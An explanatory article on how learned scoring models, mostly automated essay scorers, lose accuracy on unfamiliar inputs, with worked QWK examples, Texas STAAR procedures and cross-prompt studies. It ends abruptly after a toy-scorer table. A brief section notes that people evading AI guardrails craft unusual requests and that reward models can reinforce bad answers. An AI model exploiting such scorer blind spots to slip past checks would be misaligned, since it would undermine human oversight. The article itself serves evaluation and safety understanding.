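# How learned scoring models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how the failure is measured

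## What is a learned scorer, and when is an input unlike its training data?

A learned scorer is a model trained on examples that people have judged, which it uses to assign a score, a class or a ranking to new inputs. Schools and testing companies use learned scorers to mark essays. AI companies use them to rate a chatbot's answers and to flag requests that might be harmful. Eventually, a learned scorer is given inputs that differ from its training examples, and it still produces an output for them.

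In *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training*, Bexte, Ding and Horbach (2025) trained a scorer on 800 student essays written for one task, "The Face on Mars", and then gave it essays from fourteen other tasks, on subjects such as car-free cities and the electoral college. A scorer trained only on Mars essays can learn to use words like "aliens" and "Mars" as clues to the mark, and an essay about car-free cities is unlikely to contain either. The scorer still estimates how much better or worse the new essay is than each of 25 essays with known marks, averages the results, and returns a number on the usual scale of one to six. That number looks normal, but the scorer's agreement with human raters was 0.76 on Mars essays and 0.62 on the rest, where 1 would be perfect.

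### How an essay scorer is built

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, argued in 1966 that computers could mark essays, and built a program to do it, Project Essay Grade. *Automated Essay Scoring* (Li and Ng, 2024) describes early systems that mostly added up hand-designed measures of grammar, fluency and organisation. One of them, e-rater, judged organisation by checking for an introduction, three supporting paragraphs and a conclusion. After collections of marked essays became public in the early 2010s, researchers used statistical models to learn how much weight to give each measure, and later used neural networks to learn the measures as well. Current language models can mark an essay from written instructions, without any marked examples.

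Scoring an essay starts with a prompt (the writing task a student answers) and a rubric (the written description of what earns each score). One prompt in ASAP, a widely used public collection of marked essays, asks students to write to their local newspaper about the effects of computers on people. That prompt's rubric has six levels. An essay earns a 3 if it takes a position "but with inadequate support and details", and a 4 if the support is adequate. Reasonable people can disagree about whether support is adequate, so testing programmes train their raters and usually have two of them read each essay.

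The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the state's whole procedure. Texas first tries out new questions on students in a field test that does not count towards their results. Educators then choose "anchor" responses that clearly illustrate each score, and human raters study these and must pass a qualifying round before they score anything. Raters give each essay up to three points for ideas and up to two for language conventions. Two raters read each essay sent for human scoring, and an expert steps in if their scores differ by more than a point in either category.

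The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes a scoring engine that measures spelling, syntax and sentence variety, along with features related to meaning. For each half of the rubric, the state's contractor trains one model to predict the first rater's mark and another to predict the second's. The engine then calculates the probability of every possible total of the two marks and reports the most probable one. For a total of 2, which can arise as 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each pairing and adds the three products.

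The contractor trains these models on 70 percent of the marked responses, uses another 15 percent to combine them, and keeps the last 15 percent for validation. In validation, the engine marks responses it did not learn from, and the contractor compares its marks with the human ones. A question fails if the engine agrees with the human score noticeably less often than two humans agree with each other, or if the engine's average mark differs from the human average by more than 0.15 standard deviations. In spring 2024, every question passed on a random sample that people had also marked. The engine scored 9.69 million responses that season, and about 72 percent of them received only a machine score.

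This kind of validation uses held-out essays from the same pool as the training essays, so it estimates accuracy on future essays only if those come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of essay appear in the same proportions and deserve the same marks. Texas does not assume this, even when nothing obvious has changed. Every essay question in its spring 2024 test had been field-tested in 2022, which produced a usable model for each. The contractor still retrained every model on responses from the live test, so that the scores would reflect how students were writing and how raters were marking that year.

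Research papers are often less careful. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) calls the ability to score unseen topics a key practical requirement for any essay scorer in use, and finds that few studies of language models have tested it rigorously. One example it gives is a 2025 comparison that reported agreement of 0.81 for two fine-tuned GPT models. The test essays answered the same eight prompts as the training essays, so the figure only shows how the models score new students on familiar prompts.

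### Three ways for the data to change

Let *x* be an input, here an essay, and *y* its correct score. P(x) describes how common each kind of essay is, and P(y) how common each score is. P(y|x) is the probability that a given essay deserves a given score, as judged in practice by trained raters applying the rubric. The source data are what the developers trained and validated the scorer on, and the target data are what it is used on. Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target data in the joint distribution of *x* and *y*.

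*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) clarified the terminology at a time when researchers often gave the same concept several names or used one name for several concepts. It classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes and which part stays the same.

In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. A new essay topic is the standard case. Essays about car-free cities use different words from essays about Mars, but raters apply the same standard to both, so a given essay would get the same mark in either set. The scorer can still fail because it learned only an approximation of P(y|x), fitted to the essays it was trained on, and training did not ensure that the approximation would be accurate on other essays.

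In **label shift**, P(y), the frequency of each score, changes while P(x|y), the distribution of essays at each score, stays the same. Suppose a school trains a scorer on a strong year group and then uses it on a weaker one. Failing essays look the same as before, but there are more of them. When the text leaves the score uncertain, a sensible scorer also uses how common each score is. Suppose 60 percent of failing essays have no transitional phrases, against 20 percent of passing ones. If 30 percent of the strong group fail, an essay without such phrases has a 56 percent chance of being a fail (0.18 / 0.32, by Bayes' rule). If 60 percent of the weaker group fail, the chance is 82 percent (0.36 / 0.44). A scorer that still uses the first figure will be too lenient for the weaker group.

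In **concept shift**, P(y|x) changes, so the same essay now deserves a different score, as happens when a rubric is revised. Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, studied 500 student essays that each carried labels under six rubrics, covering skills such as analysing information, generating arguments and reasoning logically. The essays stay fixed while the correct labels change with the rubric, which makes this a very clean example of concept shift. They trained a language model on some of the rubrics and tested it on others, including the text of the new rubric in its input. When the essays were also new to the model, its label matched the human one 40 percent of the time, on a five-level scale. Training on the test essays themselves, with human labels under the old rubrics only, raised this to 47 percent. GPT-5, with no training on the task, reached 53 percent.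 Part of the difficulty probably lies in the task, since critical thinking is hard to grade under any rubric, but a written description of the new standard was clearly not enough for the models to apply it reliably.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, no one can tell label shift from covariate shift by looking at the data alone. A batch of unmarked essays might, for example, have unusually few transitional phrases. The writers may be weaker, in which case the scorer should give more low marks. Or the new task may call for fewer such phrases, in which case the marks should not change. The essays look the same either way, so someone has to mark a few of them or know where they came from to choose the right correction.

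Real changes also tend to occur together. Researchers commonly test essay scorers on ASAP by training on seven of its eight essay prompts and testing on the eighth. But Li and Ng point out that the collection mixes persuasive, narrative and source-based essays, and that the prompts often have different rubrics. The scales also differ, from 0–3 for some prompts to 0–60 for another. Holding out one prompt can therefore change the topic, the genre and the meaning of a good essay all at once. Li and Ng doubt whether this set-up makes sense, and it is at least a poor guide to the effect of changing the topic alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set combined shifts aside because they considered them rarer than shifts of a single kind and impossible to solve, but the claim that they are rarer does not fit essay scoring very well.

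### Measuring agreement: quadratic weighted kappa

The usual yardstick in this field is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It measures agreement between two sets of ordered scores, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, give the formula as

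κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Both give partial credit for near misses. On a scale with *n* levels, a pair of scores *i* and *j* earns a credit of 1 − ((i − j)/(n − 1))². With three levels, an exact match earns 1, a one-point miss earns 0.75 and a two-point miss earns nothing.

Suppose a scorer and a human rater mark the same 100 essays from 1 to 3:

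| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human 1** | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| **Human 2** | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| **Human 3** | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 20 | 55 | 25 | 100 |

The two agree exactly on 75 essays and differ by one point on 25, so Pₒ = (75 + 25 × 0.75) / 100 = 0.9375. To find chance agreement, we multiply each row total by each column total and divide by 100. This gives the table we would expect if the machine assigned its marks at random, with 39 exact matches, 50 one-point differences and 11 two-point differences. Therefore Pₑ = (39 + 50 × 0.75) / 100 = 0.765, and κ = (0.9375 − 0.765) / 0.235 = 0.73.

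If the machine gives a 1 instead of a 2 to five of the essays that the human marked 3, it still agrees exactly on 75 essays. But QWK drops to 0.60, because those five scores are now off by two levels.

Correlation is a more familiar measure than QWK, but Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, warn that it can stay high when every predicted score is too high by the same number of points. If raters mark four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a six-point scale, and a scorer gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1. QWK is 0.71, because the squared error averages 1, against 3.5 if the two sets of marks were paired at random, and 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. If the scorer's marks were all another point higher, the correlation would still be 1, but QWK would fall to 0.38.

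A common rule, which Doewes and colleagues discuss, accepts an essay scorer if its QWK with human scores is at least 0.70. This scorer passes with 0.71, even though every mark it gave is wrong. The Texas check on average marks would easily detect the problem, since one point here is more than three quarters of a standard deviation, but that check needs human marks for the essays in question.

QWK has other weaknesses that matter when comparing source and target data. It depends on the scale, as Doewes and colleagues show with three essays. When both raters give the best essay a 4 instead of a 3 and all other scores stay the same, QWK rises from 0.50 to 0.78. It also depends on the mix of scores. In an example from Yannakoudakis and Cummins, a scorer is right about 80 percent of passing essays and 80 percent of failing ones. Kappa is 0.60 when there are equal numbers of each, but 0.49 when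 there are four passes to every fail. Kappa falls under this pure label shift even though the scorer is right just as often. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed add that small datasets can also make QWK unstable or misleading. They note that the field has used it as the standard for over two decades despite the criticism.

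Because human marks contain errors, a scorer should not be expected to reach a QWK of 1. Uto (2026) argues in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that each dataset has its own ceiling on the QWK a scorer can reach. In the collection that includes the Mars essays, the human raters' agreement with each other was 0.74. The Mars scorer's 0.76 on its own topic was therefore about as good as a second human reader's agreement, and anyone who validated it only on Mars essays would have had good reason to be satisfied.

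### Learned scorers outside the classroom

A **reward model** is a learned scorer of a language model's answers. Developers typically show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. They then use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Training on the scores can push the language model towards answers unlike any that people judged.

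A **guardrail** is a classifier that flags harmful inputs or outputs of an AI system. It may check the user prompt, which is the text a person or program gives to a language model, or the model's reply. Anyone trying to get past a guardrail has a reason to write requests that differ from its training examples.

A **probe** is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its output. Developers can train a probe on labelled examples to recognise something specific, such as a harmful request. Running a probe adds little computation because the language model computes the activations anyway.

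### Silent failure

Ordinary software often crashes or reports an error when it receives an input it cannot handle, but a learned scorer usually still returns a score. A silent failure is a loss of accuracy with no error, no alarm and no visible drop in confidence. The Mars scorer loses accuracy on essays about other topics without raising an error or alarm. Whether a scorer's confidence also falls depends on its calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right.

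This becomes a safety question when a score determines a decision and nobody checks it. A student passes or fails, a guardrail lets a request through, or a language model is trained to repeat a bad answer because a reward model scored it highly. In each case the score takes effect before anyone learns the correct one, and often nobody ever does. Texas is better placed than most to catch errors, because it sends a random tenth of responses to human raters regardless of how the engine scores them. It also sends them responses that the engine scores with low confidence or that contain too much unfamiliar vocabulary. A wrong mark on any other response is found only if someone requests a rescore through the school district, for a fee that the state waives if the mark changes.

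Systematic errors do more damage in a scoring model than in a human rater because the model scores far more essays. A human rater with an odd habit affects only the essays that rater reads, and a second rater may well notice. One ninth-grade essay question in the spring 2024 test drew 478,949 responses, of which about 121,000 went to human raters, according to the state's figures. The model's score was final for the other 358,000 or so. Any systematic error in that model would have applied to all of them, and running the same model again would not have revealed it.

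## How much accuracy does an essay scorer lose on a new topic?

The Mars scorer is one of 23 that Bexte and colleagues trained, each on a single essay prompt. Its QWK loss of 0.14 was close to the average loss on new topics in the collection that includes the Mars essays, which was 0.15. In ASAP, the average loss was 0.33. Other researchers report anything from a small drop to an almost complete loss of accuracy. Some of this variation comes from the scorers, but much of it comes from the tests, which vary in how much the new essays differ from the scorer's training data.

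### Four ways to test a scorer

The easiest test uses new essays on a topic the scorer was trained on, as Texas's contractor does when it validates its models. It measures whether the scorer is accurate on essays by new students. It cannot detect reliance on topic words, because "aliens" predicts scores as well in the test essays as it did in training. The test is still worth running before any harder one, because a low QWK on a new topic could otherwise come from a scorer that was never accurate.

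Leave-one-prompt-out testing, the common design on ASAP, holds out each essay prompt in turn and trains on the rest. *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* (2020) and *Towards Prompt Generalization* (2025) both used it. The design simulates the situation of a testing company that has a large archive of marked essays and wants to launch a new question. It gives the scorer a lot of help, because one of the seven training topics may resemble the eighth. A drawback on ASAP, as Li and Ng pointed out, is that changing the prompt changes more than the topic.

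Training on a single prompt and testing on the others is a harsher test, and closer to the situation of a teacher who has one set of marked essays from last year and a new assignment this year. Nothing in the training data penalises reliance on topic words, so this design is good at exposing it. It probably overstates the loss for an organisation with a bigger archive of marked essays. It also leaves a lot unchanged, since the new essays come from the same collection, with similar students and often the same rubric.

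In the harshest design, a scorer is trained on one collection of essays and tested on another. A school that buys a ready-made scorer is in roughly this position. The students, raters, rubric, scale and usual essay length can all change at once, and the test measures their combined effect. For many buyers this is the most realistic of these tests, but it is also the hardest to learn from, because you can't tell from a low score which change caused it. The human marks in the second collection may also be less consistent, which would lower QWK however good the scorer was.

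### Training on one topic

ASAP dates from a 2012 competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. It has 12,978 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, written for eight prompts. Essay length varies widely by prompt, averaging 106 words for prompt 4 and 725 for prompt 8. PERSUADE, which includes the Mars essays, is newer and more uniform. It has about 26,000 essays on 15 prompts, all marked from one to six. Seven of its prompts give students a text to write about, and eight ask for an argument without one. The rubrics for the two kinds are nearly the same, except that essays about a text must also use evidence from it.

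Bexte and colleagues took 1,000 essays from each PERSUADE prompt, using 800 for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing. For ASAP they took 700 per prompt and used 560 for training. They tested two kinds of scorer, both using Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. One compares each essay with marked ones, as the Mars scorer does. The other is an ordinary classifier, which predicts a score from the essay alone.

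| Collection | Type of scorer | QWK on the training prompt | QWK on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | Comparison | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| PERSUADE | Ordinary classifier | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ASAP | Comparison | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| ASAP | Ordinary classifier | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Same-topic results are similar in the two collections, but on new topics the ordinary classifier keeps most of its accuracy in PERSUADE and loses more than half of it in ASAP. ASAP's differing scales cause part of this loss. To use one classifier for all eight prompts, Bexte and colleagues had to compress every mark into a range of 0 to 3, including those originally out of 60. The comparison scorer instead converts its predictions to the new prompt's scale, which may be why it did better. Either way, the ASAP figures overstate the effect of a change of topic alone.

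PERSUADE allows a cleaner estimate. Scorers trained on a prompt without a source text averaged 0.77 on that prompt and 0.69 on other prompts of the same kind, a loss of 0.08. On prompts with a source text they averaged 0.53, so changing the type of task lost a further 0.16, twice the loss from changing the topic alone. For scorers trained on a prompt with a source text, nearly all of the loss came with the change of topic. They averaged 0.74 on that prompt, 0.58 on others of the same kind, and 0.56 on prompts without a source text.

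The loss varies widely between scorers. The scorer trained on essays about driverless cars lost 0.06, while the one trained on "A Cowboy Who Rode the Waves" fell from 0.66 to 0.41. In ASAP, the scorer trained on prompt 8 fell from 0.75 to 0.30. Same-topic accuracy gives some idea of which scorer will do best on other topics. Across the 15 PERSUADE scorers, the correlation between QWK on the training prompt and QWK on other prompts is about 0.7. But the correlation between same-topic accuracy and the *size* of the loss is only about 0.3. A scorer trained on essays about phones at school reached 0.82 on its own topic, and one trained on essays about seeking multiple opinions reached 0.74. On new topics, the phones scorer fell to 0.62 and the other to 0.66. Differences this small could be chance, since each same-topic figure is based on 100 essays, but a validation report would not have shown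 that the two scorers were so close on new topics.

### Comparing essays across topics

Bexte and colleagues' remedy changes which essays the comparison scorer sees side by side in training. The earlier version of the method compared essays on the same topic. They paired essays on different topics instead:

1. Convert every mark to a scale from 0 to 1, using the range of its own prompt. On the scale of one to six, a 5 becomes 0.8 and a 2 becomes 0.2.
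2. Pair a Mars essay marked 5 with, say, an essay about car-free cities marked 2. The right answer for this pair is a difference of 0.6.
3. Run both essays through the same language model, which turns each into a list of numbers, and subtract one list from the other.
4. Train the network to predict the difference in marks from the difference between the lists.
5. Mark new essays as the Mars scorer does, adding each predicted difference to the known mark and averaging the results.

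In the next pair, the Mars essay may be the weaker one. Topic therefore doesn't indicate which essay is better, so the network has to use something else, such as a logical progression or a varied vocabulary. When Bexte and colleagues plotted the lists of numbers for the test essays, the essays clustered less by topic than under the old pairing.

They then mixed more and more prompts into the training data while keeping the total amount of data fixed, so that any gain came from variety and not from extra essays. As the number of prompts grew, accuracy tended to fall with same-topic pairs but held steady or rose with cross-topic pairs. In the most extreme case, QWK on unseen prompts was 0.55 with cross-topic pairs and 0.26 with same-topic pairs. This difference slightly overstates the benefit of cross-topic pairs, because 0.26 is far below what single-prompt scorers averaged in either collection.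 Some of the improvement comes from avoiding the loss that same-topic pairs caused when the prompts were mixed.

The new pairing also improved accuracy on familiar topics, although Bexte and colleagues had expected greater generality to reduce it. Once the training mixture included five prompts in ASAP, or six in the full PERSUADE collection, the new scorers did better on unseen topics than the old ones did on topics they had trained on. The absolute figures could probably be higher, because the team cut training from 80 passes through the data to five to save time and energy. A bigger limitation is that every test stayed within one collection. Bexte and colleagues leave open whether an essay scorer can ever be fully general.

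### Training on all the other topics

Leave-one-prompt-out tests measure how well a scorer trained on a large archive handles a new prompt. In *Composable Cross-prompt Essay Scoring by Merging Models*, Lee, Liang and Wu (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on seven ASAP prompts at a time and tested it on the eighth. Its QWK on the eighth prompt averaged 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the single-prompt scorers. The two figures come from different models and very different amounts of data, so the gap cannot be attributed to topic variety alone. The results also ranged from 0.76 on prompt 6 down to 0.26 on prompt 8. A company that relied on the average would greatly overestimate the scorer's accuracy if its next question resembled prompt 8.

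More training data is not always better, either. In a pilot study, Lee and colleagues found that an older language model, BERT, did better on ASAP's seventh prompt after training on a well-chosen subset of the other prompts than after training on all of them. Choosing that subset is difficult without marked essays on the new prompt. Their solution trains a separate copy of the model on each old prompt, records how training changed its parameters, and adds a weighted mixture of those changes to the original model. A search procedure tries different weights on unmarked essays from the new prompt. It favours weights that produce a clear-cut prediction for each essay and an overall spread of marks similar to that on the old prompts.

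With Llama, the merged model averaged 0.602 on ASAP, against 0.601 for training on all seven prompts together. The practical advantage of merging there is privacy, since a school can share a trained model without sharing its students' essays. Lee and colleagues report a clearer advantage when they trained on ASAP and tested on PERSUADE, where established methods performed poorly. The search depends on the new students' marks being spread roughly like the old ones. A much weaker year group would break that assumption, which is the label shift problem again.

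Researchers have long used unmarked essays from the new prompt. Bexte and colleagues trace research on new essay prompts back to Phandi and colleagues, who in 2015 fitted a regression to features chosen because they were predictive in the old or the new essays. In 2018, Jin and colleagues added a second stage, in which a neural network learned from the provisional marks that a general scorer had given the new essays. *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* instead used no essays from the new prompt. By 2023, researchers were training networks to represent old and new essays more similarly, so that what the scorer learned from one set would apply to the other.

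It is not clear how much the increasingly elaborate networks helped. In *Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring*, Li and Ng (2024) matched the best results on ASAP with a simple network that used only designed features of the essay. This suggests that the choice of features had mattered more than the architecture, at least on ASAP. The field had done little to explain why its best systems worked, so in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, Li and Ng (2026) examined more systematically how the main components of a leading scorer interact and how each affects its accuracy.

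The same paper studies transductive learning, in which a scorer adapts to the essays it is about to mark. Most machine learning is inductive, meaning the model must handle any future input. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026), for example, trains on unmarked essays from the target prompt but excludes the test essays, so its method is still inductive. Transductive learning suits a classroom, where a teacher has all the essays before marking any but has no time to mark a training set. Li and Ng describe theirs as the first study of transductive learning in cross-prompt scoring, although several older methods had already adapted to unmarked essays on the new topic.

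The approach has drawbacks. A testing programme that marks essays as they arrive may not have the full set in time. A student's mark could also depend on which other essays were in the set, which would be hard to justify to a parent. And unmarked essays don't show whether the marking standard has changed, so a scorer could adapt to the new topic and still apply the wrong rubric.

Marking a few dozen essays on the new prompt may be simpler. With 32 marked essays for training, the system in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* kept 91.2 percent of the performance it had with the full data, about 1,000 essays for most prompts. It also used another 32 marked essays for tuning, along with the remaining unmarked essays. Marking 64 essays would take a teacher perhaps a day or two, which would be a trivial expense for a state testing programme.

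### Changing the collection

ASAP has been the default test for so long that a method can look general when it only suits ASAP. To check for this, Li and Ng (2024), in *ICLE++*, built a collection of 1,008 persuasive essays on ten prompts, written by university students learning English and all marked under one rubric. Most are between 500 and 600 words long, so length is a weak guide to quality. Because every essay is persuasive, testing on a prompt left out of training changes the topic but not the genre.

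They then retrained leading methods on each collection. On familiar prompts, the best method without access to marks for separate writing skills reached a QWK of 0.76 on ASAP and 0.40 on ICLE++. On new prompts, a method designed for them reached 0.60 and 0.25. The familiar and new prompt figures come from different methods, so the gaps of 0.16 and 0.15 are only rough estimates of the loss from a new topic. But the change of collection clearly mattered more than the change of topic, since QWK was about 0.35 lower on ICLE++ than on ASAP for both familiar and new prompts, even after retraining.

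The two raters of each ICLE++ essay agreed with a QWK of 0.81, so inconsistent human marking does not explain the low scores. The small size of the collection may be part of the reason, because ICLE++ has about 100 essays per prompt and ASAP has about 1,600. A method's performance on ASAP was a poor predictor of its performance on these students' essays.

In *Is One Dataset Enough for Evaluation?*, Eltanbouly, Sayed and Elsayed (2026) tested this more broadly, using three datasets and eight models designed for new essay prompts. They first trained and tested the models within each dataset, then tested them on datasets they had not seen. Performance was so inconsistent that the researchers concluded that one dataset is not enough.

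The same training method can look like a major advance or a minor one, depending on which essays it is tested on. *MAPLE* (Albatarni, Bashendy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to carry over to new prompts. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, it beat strong competitors by 8.5 points of QWK, where 100 points would be perfect agreement. On LAILA, a collection of Arabic essays, it won by 3 points. On ASAP it improved scoring for only some aspects of writing, which Albatarni and colleagues link to the collection's mixed scales.

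### Do large language models remove the problem?

There is a good argument that a general-purpose language model that marks from written instructions alone should not lose accuracy on a new topic. Unlike the Mars scorer, it was not trained to score essays on one particular topic, so it has not learned to reward words like "aliens". If scorers do poorly on new topics because they were trained on old ones, removing that training should remove the loss.

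Lee and colleagues' ASAP figures allow a direct comparison between models that marked essays from instructions only (the first two columns of results) and Llama after training on the other seven prompts (the last column).

| ASAP prompt | Type of essay | GPT-4.1 mini, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasive | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
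| 2 | Persuasive | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 3 | About a text | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 4 | About a text | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 5 | About a text | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 6 | About a text | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Narrative | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 8 | Narrative | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| **Average** | | **0.43** | **0.30** | **0.60** |

Training on other topics was usually much better than no training. It doubled Llama's average QWK, raising it well above that of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The exception was prompt 8, where training on the other seven prompts lowered Llama's QWK from 0.48 to 0.26. Untrained models avoid this risk but can still score very poorly, as GPT-4.1 mini did on prompt 1, with a QWK of 0.06.

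*S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 14 collections of student work, six of them essays, with several styles of instruction. Across the essay collections, each model's QWK averaged only about 0.42 or 0.43, and the lowest score was 0.10. GPT-4o mini did much better on ASAP, where it scored between 0.92 and 0.95 with every style of instruction, higher than the usual agreement between human raters.

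The high ASAP figures are probably an artefact of combining prompts with different scales. Suppose a test pools 100 essays marked out of 4 with 100 marked out of 60. Human raters give half of the first group a 1 and half a 3, and half of the second group a 20 and half a 40. A scorer that uses only the scale gives every essay the midpoint, 2 or 30. Within either group its QWK is 0, because it gives good and bad essays the same mark. In the pooled test its average squared error is 50.5, against 442.5 if the human marks and the scorer's marks were paired at random, so its QWK is 1 − 50.5/442.5 = 0.89.

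Two comparisons support this reading. Lee and colleagues calculated QWK separately for each ASAP prompt and got an average of 0.43 for GPT-4.1 mini, less than half of what Seuti and Ray Choudhury report for GPT-4o mini. The 0.10 is GPT-4o mini's score on ASAP++, which adds marks for separate aspects of writing to the ASAP essays. Seuti and Ray Choudhury list ASAP++ with a single scale of 0 to 6, and they attribute the low score to the variety of prompts and rubrics. If the six essay collections count equally, the models' average QWK on the five other than ASAP is roughly a third, well below the 0.70 standard that testing programmes commonly apply.

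Seuti and Ray Choudhury also gave the models five marked examples from a different collection. When the models scored ASAP essays using examples from ASAP 2.0, a newer set of essays about source texts, GPT-4o mini's QWK fell by 5 percent, Gemini's rose by 9 percent, and Llama 4 Scout's fell by 96 percent. Llama 4 Scout may have copied the scale of the examples, which would greatly lower its QWK in a pooled test. The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used only one random draw of examples, but a user who pasted in last year's examples would have had no obvious reason to expect such a large drop from only one of the models.

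Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, avoided the mixed scales. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on three essay collections without showing them any marked examples. Llama 3.1 70B did best on all three. Its QWK was 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, where it gave each essay a single overall mark. On two collections of essays by learners of English, which require separate marks for skills such as grammar and organisation, its QWK was 0.41 (DREsS) and 0.32 (ELLIPSE). The larger Llama 3.1 405B scored lower than the 70B version on all three collections. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.30 on ASAP 2.0 and no more than 0.10 on the other two.

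The models mostly scored too harshly. Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar in ELLIPSE about one point lower than human raters did on a five-point scale, perhaps because human raters forgive errors that do not obscure the meaning. Describing the standard in more detail did not reliably help. The full rubric raised QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 on ASAP 2.0 but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 on ELLIPSE.

Kucia and colleagues recommend measuring a model's average error on a small set of marked essays and correcting for it. In ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect the harshness. This correction works when a model ranks essays well but is too strict. It would do little for the DREsS content marks, where Llama's average error was only 0.18 but its QWK was still 0.39, because the model marked some essays too high and others too low, and no single correction can fix both.

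These experiments don't show how well the best current models can score essays. Kucia and colleagues deliberately left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and the models in the other two comparisons were small or have since been surpassed. Stronger models may well do better. But the results undermine the argument that a scorer must be safe on new topics because it wasn't trained on any particular topic. It still has to apply a particular standard to particular students, and how well an untrained model applied that standard varied between essay collections at least as much as the trained scorers' accuracy varied between topics.

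Combining the two approaches looks more promising than choosing between them. *TRATES* (Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed, 2025) used a language model to assess essays on features drawn from the rubric, then trained a simple regression to predict marks from those assessments and more conventional measures. This method gave the best results to date on unseen prompts in a widely used essay collection, and the language model's assessments contributed the most. Training a language model directly can also work. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, a model trained on two essay prompts scored between 0.68 and 0.73 on eight others it had never seen.

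## Why does a scorer that works on one topic fail on another?

Developers train an essay scorer to reproduce raters' marks, and it can use anything in the essays that predicts them. Some clues, such as a clear line of argument, are part of good writing on any topic. Others predict marks on the training essays but not elsewhere. A new task can also change the marking scale, the kind of writing or the standard itself, so even a scorer that uses only clues to good writing could give the wrong marks.

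### Topic words

Bexte and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing Mars essays with essays about the Facial Action Coding System, another PERSUADE topic. On both topics, weak essays repeat phrases and have a limited vocabulary, while strong ones progress logically and use transitional phrases. A scorer trained only on Mars essays could rely on these shared features or on topic words like "aliens". Bexte and colleagues did not measure which words their scorer relied on, so reliance on topic words is a likely but unproven explanation for its loss of accuracy.

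Topic words probably predict marks because students who engage closely with a source text use more of its vocabulary. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) explain in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* that neural networks tend to favour features that are easy to extract, and finding a topic word such as "aliens" in an essay is much easier than judging whether its argument holds up.

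A language model's internal features can also mix an essay's quality with its topic. Jiang, Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Improving Domain Generalization for Prompt-Aware Essay Scoring via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2023). Their model represents each essay as a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. They trained it so that essays of similar quality have vectors of similar length, and essays on the same prompt have vectors pointing in similar directions. A new topic should then change a vector's direction but not its length.

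A scorer should take some account of the topic, because an essay about Mars that never mentions Mars is probably off topic and deserves a lower mark. In *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for neglecting topic-specific features. Most of those methods look for features that all topics share, such as grammar and coherence, so they are poor at judging whether an essay answers the question.

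### A toy scorer

Suppose an essay's correct mark is always one plus its number of transitional phrases. Four Mars essays contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 such phrases, so they deserve marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The better essays also discuss the source text more, and contain 2, 4, 6 and 8 topic words. A linear scorer calculates

score = 1 + *a* × (transitional phrases) + *b* × (topic words)

and fits all four essays perfectly whenever *a* + 2*b* = 1. The weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 are correct, but *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5 fit equally well, and nothing in the Mars essays favours one over the other. Many training methods settle such ties by preferring small weights. The smallest, measured by the sum of their squares, are *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. Topic words get twice the weight because their number varies twice as much.

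| Essay | Transitional phrases | Mars topic words | Correct mark | Scorer's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, weakest | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Mars, strongest | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Car-free cities, weakest | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Car-free cities, strongest | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Venus, weak | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Venus, strong | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1.8 |

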